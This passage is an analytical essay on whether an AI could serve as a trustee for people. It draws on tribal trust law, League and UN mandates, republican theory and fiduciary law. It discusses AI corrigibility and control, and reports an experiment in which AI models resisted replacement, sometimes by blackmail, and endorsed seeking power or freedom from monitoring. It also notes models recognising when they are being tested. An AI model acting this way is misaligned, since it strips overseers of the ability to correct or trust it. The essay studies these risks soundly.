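Staying out of a people's internal affairs can be uncomfortable. The Santa Clara Pueblo enrolled the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose husband was Navajo, sued because her children could not become members. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to interfere with the tribe's right to define its own membership. A benevolent trustee might well have ruled for her, but the power to correct such rules would have let the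 trustee decide who belonged to the people, which is a basic part of self-government.

The disagreement between Davis and Washburn is partly about what to call the new arrangement. Under each of Washburn's duties, the United States either decides less for the tribes or gives them more resources to act on their own decisions. A government that pays what it owes and leaves the other side alone acts more like an ally or a debtor than a trustee. So the period Washburn describes as a renaissance supports the objection to trusteeship, because self-rule grew as the trustee gave up its discretion. Termination complicates this, because the tribes still needed the trustee's money and its protection from state governments, though not its judgment.

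The courts have made this combination harder to keep. Washburn describes how the Navajo Nation tried in the 1980s to raise the very low royalty a company paid for its coal. The company met privately with the Secretary of the Interior, who then held up a decision on the rate. The Navajo Nation, under financial pressure and unaware of the meeting, settled for less. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that the Nation could not recover damages, partly because the law on mining leases was meant to give tribes the leading role. On the same day, the Court held the government liable for letting another tribe's buildings decay while the government was using them. Washburn infers that the trustee is answerable where it has full control, and much less so where it has given up some of that control.

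In a later case, the Navajo Nation asked the government to assess its reservation's water needs and make a plan to meet them, which might have meant building wells and pipelines. According to ELR's *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that an 1868 treaty had reserved the water the reservation needed but did not require the government to take active steps to secure it. The law firm Stoel Rives' *U.S. Supreme Court Limits Federal Government's Obligation to Secure Water* adds that the ruling closed off a direct suit to make the government account for those water rights. A private trustee that refused to tell the beneficiaries what it held for them would usually be in breach of trust.

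### The sacred trust of civilisation

Article 22 of the League of Nations' Covenant, which came into force in 1920, applied the language of trusteeship to much of the world. It said that some peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves" and that their well-being was a "sacred trust of civilisation". So-called advanced nations would govern them under mandates from the League. Jan Smuts of South Africa had proposed mandates for parts of the fallen European empires. President Woodrow Wilson's version applied only outside Europe, although nobody had tested whether the peoples inside or outside Europe could govern themselves.

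The mandate system had more outside supervision than the American trust. Each governing power sent yearly reports to a Permanent Mandates Commission, which asked detailed questions about labour, land, health and schools. It also asked how much tax the inhabitants paid and how much of it the government spent on their welfare. Inhabitants could send petitions, but only through the government they were complaining about. The Commission could not dismiss a governing power, and it never inspected a territory. Davis notes that the inhabitants of what are now Rwanda and Burundi paid for large projects that mainly helped Belgium extract their resources.

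In practice, the governing power largely decided when a people was ready for independence. Only Iraq became independent through the League's procedure, in 1932. The Commission had doubts, but it accepted Britain's assurance that Iraq was ready, and Britain kept its air bases there. Syria was in the same class of mandate, but the last French troops did not leave until 1946. British and French interests explain that gap much better than any difference between Iraqis and Syrians.

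The United Nations took over most of the remaining mandates after 1945 and supervised eleven trust territories. Its Charter made self-government or independence an explicit aim, and its Trusteeship Council could send missions to the territories. In 1954 one mission suggested that Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to any such timetable. A nationalist movement led by Julius Nyerere then won the territory's elections, and Tanganyika became independent in 1961.

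The UN gave Italy ten years from 1950 to bring Italian-run Somaliland to independence, and the territory became independent a few months early, in July 1960. Elsewhere the inhabitants voted, though on terms that others had set. In 1961 the people of the British Cameroons could vote to join Nigeria or Cameroon, but not for separate independence. Palau, the last trust territory, became independent in 1994.

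In December 1960 the UN General Assembly, which many former colonies had joined by then, rejected the test of readiness. Resolution 1514 declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It passed by 89 votes to none. The nine countries that abstained included Britain, France, Belgium, Australia and the United States, which between them had administered most of the trust territories.

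The resolution was controversial because territories that were poorly prepared for independence could fare badly afterward. Rwanda and Burundi became independent in 1962 with few trained officials, and both suffered mass killings within about a decade. Somalia's elected government fell to a military coup in 1969. Longer and better preparation might have helped, but by independence Belgium had governed Rwanda and Burundi for more than forty years, and had hardened the division between Hutu and Tutsi by recording it on identity cards. Anyone who thinks these countries needed more preparation would need to explain why the same trustee would have provided it. Under the resolution, a government could not cite a lack of preparation as a reason to stay, even if more preparation would be useful.

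### How far the comparison with AI holds

These trustees judged when their wards were ready, kept the accounts and set the terms of the trust. Each power made the trustees' mistakes harder to correct. The competency commissions could treat poverty as proof that a landowner was unfit, even when federal policy had caused the poverty. The account holders needed records to show what they had lost, but the government had failed to keep those records. When a treaty blocked allotment, Congress overrode it.

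A defender of AI trusteeship can fairly reply that the trustees were the problem, because they had strong interests of their own. American voters wanted Native land. Australia, Britain and New Zealand, which jointly held Nauru in trust, wanted its phosphate for their farms and took it for less than the market price. (Nauru later sued Australia over the damage from mining, and Australia settled in 1993 for A$107 million.) An AI would not need phosphate for farms of its own, but whoever builds or controls it might have interests that conflict with the beneficiaries'.

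The trustees' claims to be superior were also false. By 1830 the Cherokee had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper. The same prejudice allowed Mill to exempt supposedly uncivilised peoples from his case against despotism. But an AI might really be better than people at governing, so the loss of two-thirds of Native land does not show that a capable and disinterested trustee would do anything similar.

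But neither good intentions nor outside criticism corrected these trustees quickly. Gover accepts that some supporters of allotment hoped it would help Native people. The policy began in 1887, the Meriam Report documented its failure in 1928, and Congress did not abandon it until 1934. A better trustee would presumably make fewer mistakes this large, but if it also kept the records and decided what counted as success, people might take just as long to discover the mistakes it did make.

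The forces that ended these trusteeships might be weaker against an AI. Tribes organised against termination, and activists pressed for self-determination. In the trust territories, nationalist parties made foreign rule difficult, and the European powers were less able to pay for it after the Second World War. An AI would not face pressure to leave from taxpayers in a home country.

The test of readiness would also work differently with an AI trustee. The League's phrase "not yet able" implied that the peoples under mandate would eventually catch up with their trustees. People may never catch up with an AI, and the capability gap could grow every year. If the fund's charter ended the trusteeship only when the hundred adults could choose projects as well as the AI, they might go from choosing the better project four times in ten to eight times in ten and still fail the test every year.

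The charter could instead ask whether the adults could run the fund competently by ordinary human standards, but someone would have to judge that, and the AI would be an obvious candidate. The charter could also set an end date, as was done for Somaliland. The AI would then have ten years to train its replacements, and no power to decide that they needed longer.

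## Whether legal duties prevent domination by a far more capable trustee

An AI trustee's legal duties, including loyalty, care, disclosure and any end date in its charter, protect people only if somebody can enforce them. Defenders of AI trusteeship who rely on such duties argue that people are not at the trustee's mercy if the law restrains it. Their argument comes from the republican theory of freedom, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party.

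### The kindly master

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defends this theory, which Pettit has done more than anyone to revive. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he explains that for the Romans a free person was someone without a boss, and that their favourite illustration was the slave of a kind master. Such a master might let the slave work, travel and marry as he pleases, and never give him an order he dislikes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he does what he wants only with the master's permission. The master might change his mind tomorrow, or die and leave the slave to a crueller heir, so a sensible slave watches the master's moods.

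Slaves lacked independence secured by law, "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them". Republican theorists call this condition domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, whether or not it ever does. Domination comes in degrees, and any amount of it takes away some freedom.

The adults in the fund example could be in the slave's position without noticing, if the AI happened to agree with the majority every year.

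A state also interferes with its citizens, for example by taxing them. Republican theorists accept this if the citizens share control of the government equally. Forty people who lose a fair vote to sixty can put it down to bad luck, since they had as much control as anyone else, but the sixty cannot say that when the AI overrules them.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 challenge Pettit answers, thinks republicans have misdescribed the complaint. In his view, people can reasonably object to ranking below another person, but not simply to being exposed to power. An AI may not be a person, in which case a resident under its rule might rank below nobody except the people who control it. The republican complaint does not depend on rank. It does seem to require a will of some kind, since a flood can ruin a town without dominating it, but an AI that weighs a hospital against a clinic and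 picks one is much more like a master than a flood.

### Loyalty as a restraint on power

Most legal scholars explain the duty of loyalty in economic terms, as a way to deter trustees from enriching themselves. Criddle (2017), in *Liberty in Loyalty*, argues that the duty's main purpose is to keep entrusted power from exposing people to domination. According to a review in Jotwell, classical liberals are concerned with how likely a trustee is to abuse its position, while republicans are concerned with its ability to do so, which anyone holding entrusted power always has.

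This explains why the traditional rule was so strict. In *Keech v Sandford*, the trustee had to give up the lease even though the landlord would not have renewed it for the child. Courts can also undo a disloyal transaction, treat what the trustee bought as the beneficiary's property, or make the trustee hand over the profit. A slave had no such claims against his master. On Criddle's account, a trustee may have as much power as a master, but has no legal right to use that power however it likes.

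Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent extend the argument to governments in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*. They argue that whenever one party holds power over another, non-domination must take the form of a fiduciary relation, because the power-holder must then act with due regard for the beneficiary's interests, "taking into account his views and opinions".

A duty to consult does not by itself prevent domination, because a master who consulted his slave would still be a master. Fox-Decent and Dahlman (2015) recognise this problem in *Sovereignty as Trusteeship and Indigenous Peoples*. They begin with C. S. Lewis's remark that it would be better to live under robber barons than under "omnipotent moral busybodies", who torment people for their own good with a clear conscience, and they agree that rule by a busybody is an insult even when it serves the subject's interests. They then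 distinguish a state's duty to consult indigenous peoples about projects on their land from a duty to obtain their consent, and point out that only the second gives those peoples a veto.

Legal duties can prevent domination only if somebody can enforce them. Beneficiaries, or someone acting for them, must be able to find out what the trustee did, an independent body must be able to judge it, and somebody must be able to carry out that body's orders even if the trustee doesn't want to comply.

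### Finding out, judging and enforcing

Some human trustees already escape scrutiny. LexBlog's *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (2026), an abstract of another article by Crawford, mentions the growth of "silent trusts", which limit what beneficiaries know. An AI could easily do better by logging every decision. The residents could count the hospital's beds and compare the 1,000 units with the builders' bills.

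Omissions would be much harder to find. If the AI had thought of a screening programme that would add 400 healthy years and never mentioned it, inspecting the hospital would not reveal the omission. Inspectors would need to examine the AI's reasoning, or test how it behaves when it has something to hide. Some recent models have said during evaluations that they suspected they were being tested. That does not mean they behave worse at other times, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model recognises the test.

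Criddle's own theory points to a difficulty with having courts judge the AI's decisions. In *The Method In Fiduciary Law's Mixed Messages*, Criddle (2017) asks why courts talk so sternly about loyalty but rarely overturn fiduciaries' decisions. He answers that an ignorant judge who overrules an expert may be more arbitrary, and hence more dominating, than the expert acting alone. So if the terms entrusted a decision to the fiduciary, a court should set it aside only when it is arbitrary or capricious. If they did not, the court should still consider the fiduciary's view respectfully where the fiduciary knows more, and decide entirely for itself only where the court knows more.

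Under this rule, the AI chooses between the clinic and the hospital, and a court would almost never overturn its choice. Suppose the AI also claims that the charter lets it borrow against next year's yield, a question the charter does not leave to it. If the AI understands finance and charters better than the judge, the judge should still listen to it with respect. Judges would review its claims fully independently only on subjects they know better than the AI, and there would be fewer of these each year. As the capability gap grows, the republican reason for review therefore becomes a reason for deference, and the fund's adults, unlike shareholders, have no vote to fall back on.

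Courts can more easily enforce rules that take no expertise to apply. A judge can see that a trustee took a lease for himself without understanding the market in leases. According to Jotwell, American reformers have relaxed the ban on conflicts of interest, so that a trustee may sometimes profit from a deal that is in the beneficiaries' best interests. If that exception applied to an AI, a judge would again have to decide whether a deal was in the beneficiaries' best interests, which the judge could not do. A charter could instead forbid the AI to make any decision about its own remit, computing power or overseers, or to contract with its developer, however good the terms. Even these rules would be hard to enforce in some cases, because the traditional remedies assume that a disloyal trustee has gained property. If an AI gained influence through years of tactful persuasion, it would have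 no profit to hand over, and a court could hardly undo the effect on residents' beliefs.

Enforcement may be the weakest point of these legal duties. A human trustee who defies a court can lose their savings or go to prison, because the court can call on people stronger than the trustee. Nobody can imprison an AI, and though a court might order someone to cut off its access to the bank account, that works only if people still control that access and can manage without the AI afterwards.

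### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what happens to every common check on power when the office-holder is far more intelligent than its overseers. He thinks theorists of government have always assumed, without needing to say so, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

Rost deliberately chooses an example favourable to the AI. It holds a limited role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and lower levels of government keep everything else. People have a constitutional right to suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must reauthorise it periodically. It is also at least trying to do its job. He applies six tests and compares the AI with a human institution on each.

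| Test | Question | Human comparison | Result for a superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people accept the basis of its authority? | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Independent central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The Roman dictator | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
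| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

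Rost finds four failures that he calls structural because they come from the capability gap itself, so no way of building the AI would avoid them.

The human institutions only narrowly pass some of these tests. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but required warnings about its limits because the developer kept its workings secret. Later research found the program no more accurate than untrained volunteers. The European Commission must reconsider a draft law if parliaments holding a third of the votes object within eight weeks, but it may then go ahead. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, citing a lack of support from governments, but did not accept the parliaments' argument. After the financial crisis, regulators added layers of supervision, but the new Financial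 Stability Board had no power to enforce its standards.

COMPAS was hard to assess because a company was hiding something simple. Rost calls this opacity, and thinks better tools could fix opacity in AI systems. He contrasts it with incomprehensibility, where people could see all of an AI's reasoning and still be unable to follow it, so citizens could not judge whether to accept its reasons. If the problem is only opacity, he accepts that the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem.

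### Why the checks might fail together

A central bank that is vague about its reasoning must still answer questions from legislators, who can replace its leaders, so one weak check does not disable the others. But each check depends on legislators and their economists being able to tell for themselves whether inflation is on target. Overseers who could not evaluate an AI would be unable to follow its published reasons, test its answers, or know when to punish it. Rost finds the same dependence across his larger tests. Legitimacy requires people to understand the AI, accountability requires them to evaluate it, and non-domination requires them to contest its decisions, so all three would fail together.

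This warning matters to anyone who hopes to make an AI trustee safe by adding more safeguards, but it is too strong. The voters of Bristol got rid of Burke without having to show that he was wrong about Ireland. People who can dismiss someone for any reason don't have to evaluate that person's work first, although they will use the power better if they can. Rost himself regards sanctions as the most promising part of accountability, but he doubts whether people could stop a far more capable AI from evading them, which is a problem of force. People might lose the ability to understand an AI long before they lost the ability to switch it off, or the other way round.

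Another objection is that the result is circular. Rost's tests come from democratic and republican theory, which values reasons that everyone can follow, so an AI that nobody can follow is bound to fail them. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for human institutions, whereas rigged tests would not. He also asks whether each failure shows a fault in the AI arrangement or a limit in the theory behind the test.

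The mixed results show only that the tests are fair to human institutions. The other answer is better because it makes the finding conditional. People who think power must be justified by reasons that citizens can follow must reject an incomprehensible ruler, however good. Arneson judges power by its consequences, so he would not accept that starting point. Rost replies that even someone like Arneson needs an independent way to measure the consequences. If only the AI can tell whether "healthy years" is a good measure of health, the residents cannot use that measure to check the AI.

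Rost's definition of a "radical" capability gap creates a different kind of circularity, which is harder to remove. He calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for ordinary checks to work, so the checks fail almost by definition. His analysis explains how they would fail, but not how capable an AI would have to be for that to happen. An AI that chose hospitals far better than any human committee might still produce results that a committee could check.

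### Whether a fiduciary must be removable

Rost thinks fiduciary theory is the theory most favorable to an AI in government and also the one that a capability gap damages most. He cites Fox-Decent for the claim that people need not choose the fiduciary who serves them, but the arrangement must "remain revocable".

Fox-Decent's accounts of the theory do not support this. *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens* (Criddle and Fox-Decent 2009) says a relationship is fiduciary when one party has discretionary power over another's interests, holds it within a legal institution, for limited purposes and for the other's benefit, and the other cannot exercise that power. The list does not include revocability, which is part of Locke's version of the trust. The paper's model is Kant's account of parents, whom a child can neither choose nor dismiss. In *Sovereignty's Promise*, according to the publisher's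 summary, the state's obligation arises from its possession of "irresistible public powers". *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2009) also derives the state's duties from powers that nobody can resist.

The mistake matters because it makes fiduciary theory look more protective than it is. Under the theory, an AI's irresistible power would give it fiduciary duties, which it could satisfy by acting on everyone's behalf and giving reasons that survived independent review. Fox-Decent and Dahlman write that the state is a trustee partly because private people are incapable of exercising public powers. They mean legally incapable, since no private citizen may levy taxes. Under a far more capable AI, people could also become unable to exercise those powers in practice. The theory does not require that people be able to remove their trustee, so those who want that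 requirement have to justify it on other grounds.

### When institutions stop needing people

Courts and voters also have power because governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, a dependence that no charter mentions. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could gradually remove this need. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would lose little revenue if its people went on strike. Companies that employed few people could lobby for laws that suited them, and those laws would weaken people further. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and each step might look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

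If they are right, people could lose the final say even if an AI trustee obeyed every court order, because the officials who ought to bring a case would have less and less reason to. In the fund example, suppose the residents at first do the building work and run the clinic's reception, so they can stop a project by refusing to turn up. If machines do all of that work twenty years later, the residents can only send a complaint.

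Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that he is sceptical of this outcome if developers can cheaply make each AI do what its user intends. People could then ask their own AIs how to avoid losing power, and act on the advice while they still had some. This is a good reply to the idea that people would lose control without anyone noticing, but it is less convincing about whether they would act. A personal adviser might tell each of the hundred adults that they should all keep some of the building work, and each might still prefer that somebody else do it. The advisers would also have to be independent of the trustee.

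### Whether a good AI would accept correction

If people could no longer force an AI to obey, they would have to rely on it to obey willingly. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown even when it has reasons to resist. Rost describes ways a superintelligent AI might be corrigible. It might genuinely value accepting limits, but getting it to do so is the unsolved alignment problem. It might be built so that it cannot evade the limits, but nobody has demonstrated this for such a system. It might not be clever enough to evade them, but then it would not be superintelligent. He also leaves open the possibility that an AI might conclude by its own reasoning that it governs better when people can trust it to yield.

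Anthropic's published constitution for its AI, Claude, relies mainly on the AI's values. Anthropic asks Claude to be good and wise, but for now to place an even higher priority on not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or resist retraining to get its way. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so an AI could have bad values without knowing it, and this applies directly to an AI trustee.

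When different people's instructions about safety conflict, the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. It says this is because Anthropic is currently legally responsible for Claude, not because the company has special wisdom. That makes sense for a commercial product, but a public trustee trained the same way would accept correction from its developer, and the residents would benefit only if they could tell the developer what to correct.

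Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested whether training an AI to be good also makes it accept correction. They trained language models on three sets of principles. One described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's tradition, which pursues excellence and has a strong sense of its own dignity. Another described a subordinate agent, modelled on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave". The third was a general code of helpfulness and harmlessness. For each set, a second model criticised sample answers and rewrote them to fit the principles, and the researchers trained the language models on the results.

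They then asked whether the models would endorse 779 statements about matters such as wanting power or freedom from monitoring. Larger models also played assistants in fictional organisations. In 50 scenarios, someone with apparent authority pressed the assistant over several turns to give up a resource or accept an approval step. In another 240, the assistant learned from its inbox that the organisation planned, for example, to replace it.

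The virtuous models resisted more than the subordinate ones in every kind of test. Adding virtuous training to a model already trained on the general code made it endorse more of the risky statements, and adding subordinate training made it endorse fewer. But the subordinate models were also more willing to help with weapons, harassment and other crimes, which is a risk of training an assistant to obey whoever is in charge.

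These results apply to the fund example. Suppose the sixty vote to dismiss an AI that expects the group to lose 200 healthy years every January under its replacement. The more the AI cares about the children, the stronger its reason to resist dismissal. An AI trained simply to obey would step down, but it would also keep working for the developer if the developer seized control of the charter.

The experiment is weaker evidence about goodness than the paper's title suggests. The virtuous principles included self-worth and autonomy, so it is not very surprising that the models resisted. A different account of virtue might give more weight to respecting other people's right to decide. In the inbox test, arguing and asking for reconsideration counted as resistance, as did blackmail, but a good trustee ought to argue before it gives way. Del Pinal and colleagues also say that they measured dispositions,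 not ultimate goals, and that a virtuous superintelligence might well let people flourish. Their worry, which a slave could also have about a kindly master, is that whether it did so "would not be entirely up to us".

### More than one AI, and less for each to do

Rost analyses a single AI for simplicity, and suggests that several AIs with different goals could check one another. Suppose each of three AIs misses one serious mistake in ten. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same mistake one time in a thousand. If half of each one's misses come from a training flaw that all three share, they will all miss about one mistake in twenty, fifty times as many. Copies of one system would catch almost none of the mistakes that a single copy misses.

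If the AIs were truly different from one another, residents could treat a disagreement between them as a sign to look more closely, without having to understand any of the AIs. This would work best if the residents then decided which AI to believe. If the AIs settled disagreements among themselves, the residents would be ruled by a committee of AIs instead of a single one, and would have no more control over it.

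A narrow remit limits the damage from a mistake, but Rost expects remits to grow. Legislators may hand over more work because the AI did the last job well. In an emergency, it may act outside its authority and win approval afterwards because it succeeded. Problems also overlap, so an AI that runs hospitals has a reason to get involved in housing. Rost proposes constitutional limits that are hard to relax, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle boundary disputes. These would help, although the constitutional limits would make it harder for people to change their minds, and the independent body would need judges who can understand the disputes.

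Republican theorists would add that a legal limit does not reduce what an AI can do. An AI with authority over one fund, but access to the electricity grid, has the power of a much larger office. It makes more sense to limit its access too, so that it can pay builders and do nothing else. Rost also suggests restricting AIs to subjects where people can judge the outcome, which would favour having them build hospitals over having them decide how much the old should give up for the young.

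### Authority that runs out, and people who can take over

The Roman Republic appointed dictators for emergencies, with full authority for no more than six months and a duty to preserve the existing constitution. Rost recounts that Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. A time limit is easier to verify than most checks on an AI, because the residents could tell from the date that the AI's term was over, without understanding any of its forecasts.

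The limit on a Roman dictator's term worked while he depended on other Romans, who expected him to step down and could make trouble for him if he didn't. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be access that expires. For example, the fund's bank could stop accepting the AI's payments on 31 January unless the residents issued a new authorisation. As long as the AI does not run the bank, this is much better than a clause requiring the AI to stop.

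It also works only if people can still run the fund themselves, so a charter could require them to run it without the AI for one month each year. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because it was concerned that heavy use of automation was eroding their skills. A month of human management would cost the residents some money every year, and the AI could probably show them exactly how much. That figure would give them a reason every year to cancel the exercise, so it would be unwise to let the AI decide whether to hold it.

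This would let the residents do without the AI's medical forecasts, though it would not show whether the forecasts were right. A court's order for the AI to stop would therefore have some force.

### A trustee that always yields

Suppose an AI has obeyed every vote and court order for fifty years, although it could have ignored them all. Someone who agrees with the classical liberals in Jotwell's account that freedom depends on the risk of interference could reasonably be satisfied. A strict republican would still object that the residents govern themselves only because the AI allows it, just as a master who always does what his slave asks is still a master.

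The strict view has an awkward consequence for democracies, however, because most have an army that could overthrow them but chooses not to. If the bare ability to disobey amounts to domination, the Norwegian army dominates Norwegian voters, and perhaps nobody has ever been free.

Republicans can answer that an army is made up of many people rather than a single master. A general who wants to seize power needs thousands of them to go along, and each might refuse or report the plot. An AI that ran the power stations and the police would need no one else's cooperation, and a thousand copies of it would be no safer than one if they all reasoned alike. On this answer, safety depends on how many separate minds would have to change before people lost control, and that number can be large even when all of them obey by choice.

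It also matters who controls the AI's disposition to yield. If the residents chose it, can test for it, and can prevent the AI from altering it, it works more like an external constraint than like a master's goodwill. If the AI adopted it for its own reasons and could drop it for other reasons, the residents depend on the AI's reasons. Nobody can yet fully test for this disposition, particularly in a system that may suspect it is being tested.

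The Roman dictator Sulla gave up power by choice. He had captured the city with his own army and become dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, and nobody could have forced him to resign. According to the biographer Suetonius, Julius Caesar said that resigning showed Sulla did not know his ABC. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Developers replace their AI systems much more often than Rome changed dictators, and each new version might reason differently from the one that gave up power.
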